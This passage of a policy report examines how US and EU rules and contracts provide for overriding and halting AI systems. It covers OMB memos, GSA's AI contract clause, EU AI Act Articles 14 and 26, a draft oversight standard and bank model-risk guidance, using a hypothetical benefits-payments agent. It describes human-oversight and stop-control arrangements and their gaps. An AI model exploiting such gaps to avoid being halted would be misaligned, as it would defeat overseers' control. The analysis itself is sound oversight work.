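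Some deployed systems are probably among the 317 as well. The vendor list accounts for 96 of the inventory's 128 answers about appeals but includes almost nothing from the VA. The other 32 answers are too few to cover the VA's 90 deployed uses, so most of the VA's answers must be blank. OMB last updated its file on 14 April, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, and may have used a version of the VA's list from before the department added its answers. The file does not include Homeland Security's July revisions.

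The last column of the table is therefore the closest available guide to systems in operation, and it shows that fewer than a third had a finished fail-safe. Many of the answers probably date from January, when agencies could still run a system while working on its safeguards. Brookings, which also counted "in progress" as incomplete, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information.

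"In progress" may also mean very little. In the vendor list, Justice gave that answer about appeals for all 51 of its deployed systems, including licence plate readers, a medicine cabinet that dispenses drugs automatically and a program that reads text aloud for people with disabilities. It seems unlikely that anyone examined such different tools one by one and found them all at the same stage. If Justice answered the fail-safe question the same way, its systems would account for most of the 81.

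An agency reports a fail-safe as "established" by picking that answer from a menu, and the inventory has no field for what triggers the fail-safe, what state it leaves the system in or when anyone last tested it. AI Analytics labels the row "Human failsafe", but OMB's question doesn't mention a human, and none of the risk questions is about whether staff can override or halt the system. The claims agency could truthfully report a fail-safe that only covers a lost connection. The answers also don't show whether anyone is available to step in. An Agriculture Department official said in October that his agency no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

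### What auditors have checked

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found problems with the inventories. In one early audit, it told fifteen agencies to add missing information and bring their inventories into line with the guidance. In another, it recommended that Homeland Security verify what its offices submit. This still seems necessary, because the vendor list has two entries with different answers for Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs taken by immigration officers. Customs and Border Protection answered that an appeal process was not applicable, while ICE answered that one was in progress.

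The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI. In September 2026, its inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The agency therefore had no reliable way of knowing whether it had any.

The inspector general pointed to a pilot with Palantir that looks for fraud in pandemic relief loans and was missing from the inventory. He believed it was high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. They could perhaps have relied on the exemption for pilots, but that would have required the Chief AI Officer to certify and track the project. The agency had already announced in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better way to identify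 high-impact AI, and he will keep them open until managers show that they have carried them out.

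## Whether government contracts pass the demand on to sellers

M-25-21 places no duties on sellers, so OMB's oversight rules affect the AI an agency buys only if someone writes them into the tender or the contract. OMB's acquisition memo, M-25-22, could help with this because it sets out what agencies' AI contracts should cover, and so could a standard GSA clause, 552.239-7001, which supplies ready-made terms for products built on large language models (LLMs). Both make it easier for an agency to test a product and to drop it. But M-25-22 doesn't name any way to override or halt AI, and GSA's clause is much clearer about the government's right to suspend a product than about any feature for stopping one.

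### What OMB tells agencies to write

OMB issued M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), in April 2025, on the same day as M-25-21. It tells agencies to think about risk before they approach sellers. An agency must work out how it might foreseeably use the system and, as far as practicable, whether any of those uses would be high-impact. When practicable, it must also put the answer in the tender. Bidders for a high-impact system need to know what documents the agency will want from them, for example for its impact assessment. The agency must then test the products on offer, as far as practicable.

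The most important provision for control in M-25-22 is a line in its list of contract terms requiring contracts for high-impact uses to "ensure compliance with minimum risk management practices" under M-25-21. These include the fifth practice, on human oversight and fail-safes, along with its qualifications. M-25-22 itself doesn't mention overriding, halting or fail-safes.

The claims agency could therefore write that the contractor will support its compliance with M-25-21, and reasonably believe it had done what OMB asked. The seller would have to guess whether "intervention" meant an approval screen, a stop control or a telephone number. A contract also can't ensure compliance on its own, because the agency itself must carry out some of the practices, such as training operators and hearing appeals.

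An agency that knows what it wants can do much better. Vought strongly encourages agencies to specify the results they need and leave the design to the seller, which suits a stop control well. The claims agency would have to come up with the requirements itself, but it could require the agent to stop acting within a minute of a supervisor's instruction and to cancel any suspensions it has already scheduled. It could also require the seller to demonstrate both before being paid. The seller would then know what to build, and the agency could time the stop to check that it meets the requirement.

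OMB is more specific about testing systems and about replacing or retiring them. Contracts must let the agency monitor performance and risks regularly, perhaps every quarter. When an agency tests a system independently, it must use its own data, which the seller should not be able to see, and the seller must give it enough access and time. Contracts must also address lock-in, for instance with terms on moving data and models to another supplier. Where practicable, agencies should decide what would make them retire a system, such as rising costs or worse performance.

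These terms make it easier to stop using the AI. OMB asks for less on updates, only encouraging agencies to require that sellers return to the previous version if a new one falls below the performance standards, and asking them to consider requiring notice of new features. If an update made the payments agent misread addresses, going back to the old version might be the quickest fix, but somebody would still have to halt the agent while the seller made the change.

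OMB's terms also reach contracts slowly. They apply to tenders issued from 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo, and to older contracts once an agency uses an option to renew or extend them. National security systems and intelligence agencies are exempt, as are common commercial products that happen to contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

### A means of intervention in GSA's first draft

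GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies across the government order commercial products. A clause in those contracts can reach many sellers without each agency negotiating its own terms. GSA released the first draft of its AI clause in March 2026, soon after the government's public break with the AI company Anthropic (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

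The draft was more demanding on oversight than OMB's memo, because sellers would have had to provide a means of oversight and intervention whether or not the use was high-impact. GSA also asked for "traceability", and it listed minimum features for that but none for intervention. At a minimum, a system that reasons in steps, retrieves documents or acts as an agent would have had to summarise its steps and decision points, explain why it passed a task to a particular model, and link to the sources it used.

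With such a record, a caseworker at the claims agency could see that the agent had suspended a payment because it mistook an old letter for a new one, and could override the decision with some confidence. But the caseworker would usually learn this after the agent had acted. A seller could supply every feature on GSA's list without building a way to interrupt the agent.

The duty would at least have been hard to remove through negotiation. GSA's draft let an agency and a seller agree to change several parts of the clause for a particular order, including those on data rights, privacy and model updates, but not the paragraph on oversight or the government's right to suspend use. Sellers would also have had to make commercial efforts to follow, on request, any AI directives that OMB issued during the contract. If OMB had later required a stop control for AI agents, an agency could have asked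 for one without waiting for its next tender.

Other parts of the draft were about the government's control over the seller. Sellers would have had to grant an irrevocable licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, and the AI could not have refused requests on the basis of a seller's discretionary policies. GSA seems to have been at least as worried about a seller withholding AI from the government as about an agency being unable to stop the AI.

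### What changed by October

GSA published a second draft in June, took comments until 3 August and released the final text at the end of September. The June draft had a new title and, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), shifted its focus from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding the data within them. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that the draft covered only contracts in which an LLM would process government data.

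| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI capabilities of any kind | LLMs that process government data | Products the government buys in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Right to suspend use | Until the seller fixes performance problems | Until the seller fixes the problems identified | At any time |
| Seller's liability for decommissioning after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, if the seller broke the "unbiased AI" terms | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
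| Other companies involved | The contractor answers for every service provider | The contractor passes terms to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | The contractor passes terms to subcontractors that handle government data |

The narrower coverage matters because much high-impact AI does not use a language model. If the claims agency's first-year risk score is an ordinary statistical model, the March draft would have covered it, but the final clause does not. The same is probably true of gunshot detectors and licence plate readers. The final clause covers agentic systems built on LLMs, so it would apply to the second-year payments agent.

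According to Will and to Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause requires a seller, among other things, to:

- protect government data, and give companies that provide hosting, support or maintenance only the access they need to perform the contract;
- tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause;
- tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safety guardrails or worsens performance;
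- make its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and pass the terms on to those that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data;
- accept that the clause overrides its own conflicting policies and terms of service;
- provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how an agency sets up the LLM.

The government also keeps the right to run automated tests of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses.

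Neither notice period helps much in an emergency. The 72-hour rule covered security incidents in the March draft, but the final version covers violations of the clause, and an agent could suspend the wrong people's payments without its seller violating anything. The seven-day rule may cover a faulty update, but an agent can do a lot of damage in seven days. The agency would need its own monitoring to notice the problem sooner, and its own way to stop the agent.

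It is less clear whether GSA kept the means of intervention it proposed in March. The June draft still required sellers to disclose the steps between input and output. Will's account of the final clause describes testing, notices and suspension in some detail, but mentions no means for staff to override a decision or halt a running task. Even if GSA kept the March wording, a seller could argue that an approval screen was enough. The duty to provide "technical capability" might help an agency that wanted more, but only if the agency could point to a requirement in the clause that depended on a stop control.

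### The right to suspend use

The right to suspend use, by contrast, became stronger. In March, GSA tied it to "performance issues", and the law firm Parker Poe (2026) describes a similar condition in the June draft. The final clause has no such condition.

The earlier wording would have left room for a dispute about whether the product had performed badly. That could have been awkward for an agency trying to follow OMB's memo, because an agency can fall short of the minimum practices even when the software does everything the seller promised, for instance if it loses the staff who oversaw the AI. Under the final clause, the agency can suspend use without finding fault with the product.

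The June draft had also made termination slower. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that an agency would have to give the seller written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. A right to suspend use is useful during that time because the agency can keep the AI out of service while the seller works on the problem.

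But the right mainly settles whether the agency may stop, which leaves practical questions open. If a contracting officer emails the seller on Friday afternoon and the seller closes the agency's accounts on Monday, an agent running on the seller's computers could keep working through its queue over the weekend. The agency could also tell its staff to stop using the product. That works for a chatbot but does little to stop an agent that no longer needs prompting. To make the right useful, the contract would also need to specify who can give the order, how quickly the seller must act on it and what happens to unfinished tasks.

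### What sellers objected to

Sellers disliked much of the clause, but their most publicised complaints were not about stopping AI. In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The software trade group BSA warned that the draft would limit the government's access to cutting-edge products. The law firm Alston & Bird lists further objections, including that the clause overrode standard commercial licences and might conflict with the law on how agencies buy commercial products.

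GSA accepted several of these points. It removed most of the language on unbiased AI and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM answer factually. It exempted AI that contractors use only internally, and it relaxed the rules on foreign control for fully open models. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

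GSA made one concession that may affect oversight. Some commenters wanted it to stop counting logs and other system-generated data as government data. The March draft had counted logs but not purely technical data, such as processing times. The final definition also excludes "technical system-level generated information". Depending on how agencies and sellers read that phrase, an agency might have a weaker claim to some records of what an agent did and when. The agency would need those records to find and reverse the agent's mistakes after halting it.

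The objection most relevant to controllability concerned companies in the middle of the supply chain. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that system integrators, which build products on other companies' models, cannot compel those companies to disclose a model's intermediate steps. The objection is fair, because a small firm that builds the claims agency's agent on a large developer's model probably has to accept the developer's standard terms, whatever it has promised the government.

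The argument is much weaker against a stop control, because the integrator normally controls the program that carries out the model's requests and can stop it without the developer's help. If GSA had asked integrators for a way to halt their agents, most could probably have provided one.

The right to suspend use became broader while GSA was conceding other points, perhaps because the right requires little work from sellers. A company that already runs its product as an online service can close a customer's account without building anything new. A control that safely halts an agent in the middle of a task and leaves the files in order takes engineering work, so a rule requiring one might have met more resistance.

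### Model clauses that name override and stop

The EU model contractual clauses for public procurement of AI are more specific. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025 as a template that public bodies can attach to their contracts. The full version, for high-risk AI, requires the supplier to build in measures that let the people overseeing the system disregard, override or reverse its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The wording closely follows the human-oversight article of the EU AI Act.

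A supplier that signed these terms could not meet them with an approval screen alone, because the terms list override and interruption separately. A city that received an agent without a working stop control could also enforce the contract itself, without waiting for a regulator to enforce the Act. But the template is voluntary, and a buyer still has to add details such as how quickly the system must stop. The clauses probably add the most where the Act's own duties do not apply, since a provider that already has to build in a stop control takes on little extra by promising one.

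There seems to be no published count of how many signed AI contracts or tenders in Europe or the United States name a way to override or halt the system. Such a count would be the best evidence of whether buyers pass their duties on to sellers. GSA's clause is too recent to supply much evidence. It took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to the Schedule contracts on 6 November. Contracting officers can also choose to add it to existing contracts.

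Private buyers may copy parts of the clause, though they have no duty to. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends copying its combination of notice of a model change, access to the new model, and tests that the buyer runs itself. Zava does not assume that a private company has GSA's bargaining power, and gives priority to terms that connect a promised right to something the buyer can test. To test the right to suspend use, the buyer would stop the payments agent during a trial and count how many letters still went out.

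## The EU duty to build in and staff a way to override and stop

The EU AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI to design it so that people can override and interrupt it, so buyers in the European Union may soon get a stop control without asking for one. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to put someone in charge of overriding and interrupting it. OMB's memo requires neither in such plain terms. The EU duties do not apply yet, because an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to start, and delayed them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

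If the claims agency were in an EU country, its risk score and its payments agent would probably both be high-risk, because the Act lists AI that public authorities use to decide who gets or keeps essential benefits. The agency would also find it harder to avoid that classification by arguing that its caseworkers make the real decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines from the European Commission treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, because it cannot change a system's intended purpose. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not those that profile individuals, as a risk score does.

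### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the duty on sellers. It first sets a general requirement that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, so a year-end audit would not be enough. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the seller could reasonably foresee.

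The seller must then supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
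5. Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state.

The fourth item covers several kinds of override, which have different requirements. A caseworker who only reads a risk score can disregard it without any special feature. If the score automatically puts claims into the fraud queue, the caseworker needs a way to move a claim out again. Reversing a decision that has already taken effect is harder, because the software has to record what it changed and be able to change it back. A caseworker can decide not to use the system for a particular claim only if the agency still has a way to process claims by hand.

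The fifth item requires a way to halt the system, which OMB's memo never names. A seller that supplied an agent with only an approval screen would have a weak argument that the word "intervene" makes this enough, just as it would under the EU's model procurement clauses.

The "safe state" requirement makes the seller's job harder. Someone could stop the claims agent instantly by revoking its password, but that could leave a claimant with the old payment cancelled and the new one not yet set up. A proper stop control would finish or undo that change first. The Act does not define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching one.

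This part of Article 14 also depends on a person noticing the problem and acting. The Act's only provision for a mechanism that works when nobody is watching is a sentence in Article 15, under which sellers may make a system robust through backup or fail-safe plans. The Act covers halting a system more clearly than OMB's memo does, but its provision on fail-safes is weaker.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives sellers some discretion, much as "when practicable" does for US agencies. But Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a seller could not excuse a missing stop control by pointing to its usual practice. A regulator can also disagree with the seller's judgement, while US agencies mostly review their own decisions.

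Article 14 ends with a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces on camera footage. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Those authorities are likely to be among the main users, so the exception could cover much of the technology's use.

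### What the seller can leave to the buyer

The seller may build oversight measures into the product when technically feasible, identify measures for the buyer to carry out, or do both. For the claims agent, the seller would presumably build the stop control and the screen for reversing decisions. It might leave the agency to keep a supervisor on call overnight and have a second caseworker check large suspensions.

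The seller has to describe all these measures in the instructions for use, and the Act requires the buyer to follow them, so a seller can create legal duties for its own customers. This makes sense when the customer is better placed to do the work, as with staffing. But a seller could also save money by building in fewer measures and writing longer instructions. It might tell the agency to stop the agent by disconnecting it from the payment system, and call that a "similar procedure" to a stop button. Whether this would satisfy Article 14 probably depends on whether the agency can actually disconnect the agent and what state that leaves the claims in.

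### What the buyer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the buyer to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The second duty addresses the lack of clear authority that Perez found in cases of biased risk scoring. If the claims agency let caseworkers change a score only with a director's permission, it would have trouble showing that they had the necessary authority. "Support" presumably includes enough time to look at the cases.

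The buyer must also monitor the system. If the buyer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the seller or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The buyer doesn't have to wait until someone has been harmed or it understands the cause.

Article 26 has no equivalent of OMB's waiver for critical operations, so a buyer that depends heavily on its AI must still suspend it. The buyer therefore has the same reason as a US agency to choose AI it can easily remove. However, the Act sets no deadline for completing the suspension and doesn't specify when the buyer may resume using the system.

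Under the Act, police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. They can request it up to 48 hours after starting. If the authority refuses, the police must immediately stop that use and delete the personal data linked to it.

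Banks already have to follow rules on internal governance, and doing so counts as fulfilling the Act's monitoring duty. This exception mentions only monitoring, so a bank probably still has to suspend a dangerous system.

Some buyers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover AI used in critical infrastructure or by ordinary private employers to screen CVs.

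The assessment must describe how the buyer will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The buyer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The claims agency would therefore have to describe its arrangements for stopping the agent before the agent handled a real claim, and could discover at that point that it had none. But the Act doesn't require the buyer to test the arrangements it describes. A buyer may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the seller, so some descriptions could be rather generic.

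### What a breach can cost

Sellers and buyers both face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and mid-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures. A seller that supplies no way to stop its system breaks Article 16, which requires a seller's systems to meet the design rules. A buyer that assigns nobody to oversee the system, or keeps using it despite a risk, breaks Article 26.

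The list of provisions that carry this fine, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, does not include the rights assessment, and the 2026 amendments did not add it. Member states must still set penalties for any breach of the Act, so a country could penalize a failure to do the assessment under its own rules. Each country also decides how far it will fine public authorities. The claims agency might therefore face no fine, and an order to take the system out of service could be the bigger threat.

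### What is left for the buyer to demand

Once these duties apply, a bank may buy a credit-scoring product with an override screen it never asked for. It should still want evidence that the screen works, because the bank is responsible for its own oversight and will have to rely on what the seller built.

The seller has to declare that its product complies and put a CE marking on it, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the seller checks its own product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, notes that among those uses only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

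The seller's technical file is meant for regulators, while the buyer receives the instructions for use. A careful buyer would ask to read those instructions before signing, to learn how many staff it needs and what they must be able to do. It would also ask for a demonstration of the stop control and records of earlier tests. The Act doesn't give buyers a general right to either, so a buyer would have to require both in the contract, perhaps alongside the EU's model procurement clauses.

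Requests for demonstrations would also be a better sign of what buyers want than sales figures, especially when the buyers could have simply accepted the CE marking.

### How the text handles four hard cases

A credit-scoring model may have nothing to stop, because it scores an applicant in a fraction of a second and then does nothing until the next request. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, still lists credit scoring that denies people loans as a high-risk use. The important control here is override, so a loan officer needs to see what produced the score and be able to approve the loan despite a low score.

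If the bank has connected the score to automatic refusals, a stop control becomes useful again, but it belongs in the bank's own lending software. The bank could reach a reasonable safe state by switching off the automatic refusals and sending applications to staff. Some banks might also run the model overnight on all their customers and cut credit limits in bulk. If someone stops that job halfway, someone has to decide whether to restore the limits it has already cut.

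In a hospital, stopping an AI system suddenly can be more dangerous than letting it continue. The Commission's overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk safety component. If the software controlling an instrument froze, the instrument might keep pressing on tissue. A safe state could mean holding still, withdrawing slowly or handing control to the surgeon, depending on the operation and the moment. Article 14 allows for this because it requires a halt in a safe state, but not an instant one.

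The seller has to work out those states in advance, and the hospital has to keep surgeons who can finish an operation without the AI. The duty to suspend use is easier to follow between operations than during one. Medical-device law may also replace some of the AI duties. Under the amended Act, the Commission can limit them where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

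Article 14 refers to reversing the system's "output", but it is unclear whether this covers payments an agent has already sent. Suppose the claims agency lets its agent pay approved claims, and the agent pays 300 people twice before anyone notices. The stop control prevents further duplicates. But the Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so a seller could argue that the output was the decision to pay, which staff can cancel in the file, and that the agency is responsible for recovering the money.

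That reading probably fits the Act's wording, but it would leave the agency with a nearly useless control. A better design would hold each payment for a few hours, so that reversing the decision in that time also stops the payment. The requirement to match oversight to the agent's autonomy supports such a delay, though the Act doesn't mention one. The agency would also need the agent's logs to find the duplicates. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and buyers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

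These protections depend on what the agent is used for. If a company gave a similar agent control of its supplier invoices, Article 14 would probably not apply, even with far more money at stake, because paying suppliers is not a listed high-risk use.

The last case is a buyer that adapts a general-purpose system. The claims agency might buy an assistant designed for drafting letters and set it up to decide claims. Under Article 25, a buyer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties. The agency would then have to supply its own override and stop controls, and could be fined as a provider if it didn't.

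The original seller must help the agency comply by sharing documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The seller is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many sellers will want to specify this, which would leave the agency to comply by itself.

The sentence may not protect a seller whose advertising contradicts it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if the seller presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the seller's examples or marketing promote those uses. The seller's marketing could therefore determine whether the seller or the agency has to provide the stop control.

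If the agency instead builds its own agent on another company's model, it is the provider from the start. Halting that agent should be fairly easy, but explaining the model's output is harder without the developer's help. The Act requires the agency and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the agency needs, and the 2026 amendments made breaches of this rule subject to the €15 million fine. The rule will give European integrators a legal basis for requesting information that American integrators told GSA they could not compel model developers to disclose.

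### The delay and who it affects

Parliament adopted its position on the amending law on 16 June 2026, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. It is formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The duties now start on these dates:

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
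| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant design change | Only after a significant design change |

The amending law removed most of the AI Act's direct duties for AI in machines. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

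Parliament and the Council said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that would help sellers comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Going ahead in August 2026 would have raised costs and left companies unsure what a regulator would accept. The law firm William Fry, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, considers this justification defensible but thinks the delay sends sellers and buyers a mixed signal, since they have more time to meet duties that have hardly changed. Companies that prepared for the original date also gain little over those that waited.

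The reasons for delay are less convincing for some duties than for others. A bank can give its loan officers authority to overrule a score, or stop using a system that appears to be harming people, without a European standard. Lawmakers could have started those duties on time and delayed only the technical ones. But the buyer's duties depend on the seller's instructions, which sellers would not yet have been required to write. Starting only some duties would have been awkward, though probably still better for the people affected than starting none.

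The treatment of older systems creates a more lasting problem. The cut-off moved along with the start date, so products launched during the extra sixteen months are also exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the product line, not only the copies already sold. In 2029, a bank could buy a credit-scoring product that was launched in November 2027 and has no override screen. This result is hard to reconcile with the aim of Parliament and the Council to simplify the rules "without reducing the level of protection".

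The exemption may not last long for software that sellers redesign often, but it gives them a reason to avoid significant changes, possibly including useful ones. Buyers will also have to ask whether a product was built to the new rules, so for some years they may still need to demand a stop control themselves.

### The unfinished standard and guidelines

A European standard on human oversight is meant to turn Article 14 into technical requirements that engineers can build to and test against. Following the standard will be voluntary, but once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, regulators must presume that products built to it meet the legal requirements it covers.

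The German standards body, DIN, published the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the draft's contents, which address several of the gaps in the Act. The draft has separate requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. It also covers how quickly people need to react, what to do when they cannot intervene in real time, and how much risk a seller may leave for the buyer's own measures to control.

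The draft groups oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. An ordinary credit score might need mainly review after the event. A payments agent would need more, because reviewing a payment afterwards can't stop it.

The plan for the standard has changed during drafting. The German engineering association VDE describes an earlier plan to cover human oversight in Part 1 of the series, together with logging and transparency. In March 2026 it was in a new Part 3, which ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from Serbia's standards institute, lists under the title "Transparency and human oversight". By August only human oversight remained in the title. The drafters still have to address the comments and get the text approved, and the Commission then has to cite it. The standard can help sellers meet the first deadline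 only if all of this happens before December 2027.

The Commission's guidelines are also behind schedule. Its draft on which systems count as high-risk came out on 19 May 2026, after an initial deadline in February (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The consultation ran until 23 June. The guidelines are not binding, and they cover classification, not the design of oversight.

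The Commission must issue further guidelines on applying the design requirements and the buyer's duties, including Articles 14 and 26. The amending law sets no deadline for these guidelines. It requires separate guidance by 1 August 2027 on how sellers can combine the AI rules with existing product law. That guidance should help makers of medical devices more than the claims agency.

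## Finance: guidance on questioning models and rules on stopping trading algorithms

Banks and trading firms relied on software for large decisions long before governments wrote rules about AI. Financial regulators address errors in that software in two ways. Bank supervisors publish guidance on how a bank should test and question its models, such as those that score loan applicants. Market regulators require firms that trade by computer to block or cancel bad orders. The trading rules are binding and require a working control, while the bank guidance mostly concerns judgement.

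The speed of the harm probably explains much of the difference. A credit model that underrates risk loses money over months or years as borrowers default, so the bank has time to discuss the problem. A faulty trading algorithm can ruin a firm within hours. AI agents don't fit this division well, because an agent that makes payments for a bank can do damage quickly, while the bank's supervisors rely on guidance developed for slow models.

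### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, was the main US text for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covered any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into quantitative estimates, including credit scores, fraud scores and loss forecasts.

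The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that objective and informed people examine a model critically, find its limitations and get it changed. The regulators thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a bank's credit model rates every self-employed applicant as a bad risk. If the validator's bonus depends on launching the model, she has a reason to keep quiet about the flaw. If she lacks the training, she may never notice it. And if the head of lending can ignore her report, the flaw may never be fixed.

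Influence is the part closest to controllability, because it gives someone outside the business the standing to have a model changed or withdrawn. The claims agency's caseworkers might lack that standing even if their override screen works well.

The regulators also wanted banks to limit how they used imperfect models. Senior managers could respond to a known weakness by adjusting the output, restricting the model's use or also relying on other models. A longer document attached to the letter was stricter about serious flaws. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to bar the model or tightly restrict its use until it had fixed them. If nobody could fix them, the bank was to reject the model. In effect, banks are expected to discontinue bad models, much as federal agencies are under OMB's rule, although a bank's own staff decide what counts as bad.

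The attachment also said that users of almost any model will sometimes override it by ignoring, altering or reversing its output. It told banks to record these overrides, ask why they happened and track how they turned out. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, was a sign that the model needed rebuilding.

For instance, loan officers might approve 300 applicants whom the model would have refused. If those borrowers repay as reliably as everyone else, the model is probably too strict, but if a third of them default, the officers probably misjudged them. The bank can only check this if its software lets officers change a result and records who did it and why. This guidance therefore gave banks a reason to ask sellers for an override function with a log.

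Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats an override mainly as protection against a single bad decision. The bank regulators also treated overrides as evidence of whether the model works, which is a good idea that most rules on human oversight lack.

Banks were to validate models they had bought the same way as models they had built. Sellers often keep their code and data secret, so the attachment said a bank might have to rely more on testing the outputs. It also told banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to have contingency plans in case the seller stopped supporting a model or went out of business. A bank with such a plan can also drop a model by choice, since the preparations are largely the same.

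The 2011 guidance did not require banks to be able to halt a system. A bank could have complied fully while running an overnight job that cut customers' credit limits and that nobody knew how to interrupt. The omission made sense at the time because the guidance dealt with estimates, not software that acts on them.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that text with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that introduced the new guidance, attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The new guidance gives fewer instructions and leaves more for each bank to decide.

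| Subject | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All that the regulators supervised, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Effective challenge | A guiding principle | Part of sound practice |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use call for |
| Staff overrides | Record and analyse them | Not mentioned |
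| Loss of a seller's model | Have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |
| Simple rule-based software | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The guidance keeps effective challenge almost unchanged. The Federal Reserve still says the people who carry it out should have the expertise, the independence and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The guidance also still allows for cases where a bank has to use a model before anyone has validated it, perhaps because of an urgent business need. Sound practice then includes limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

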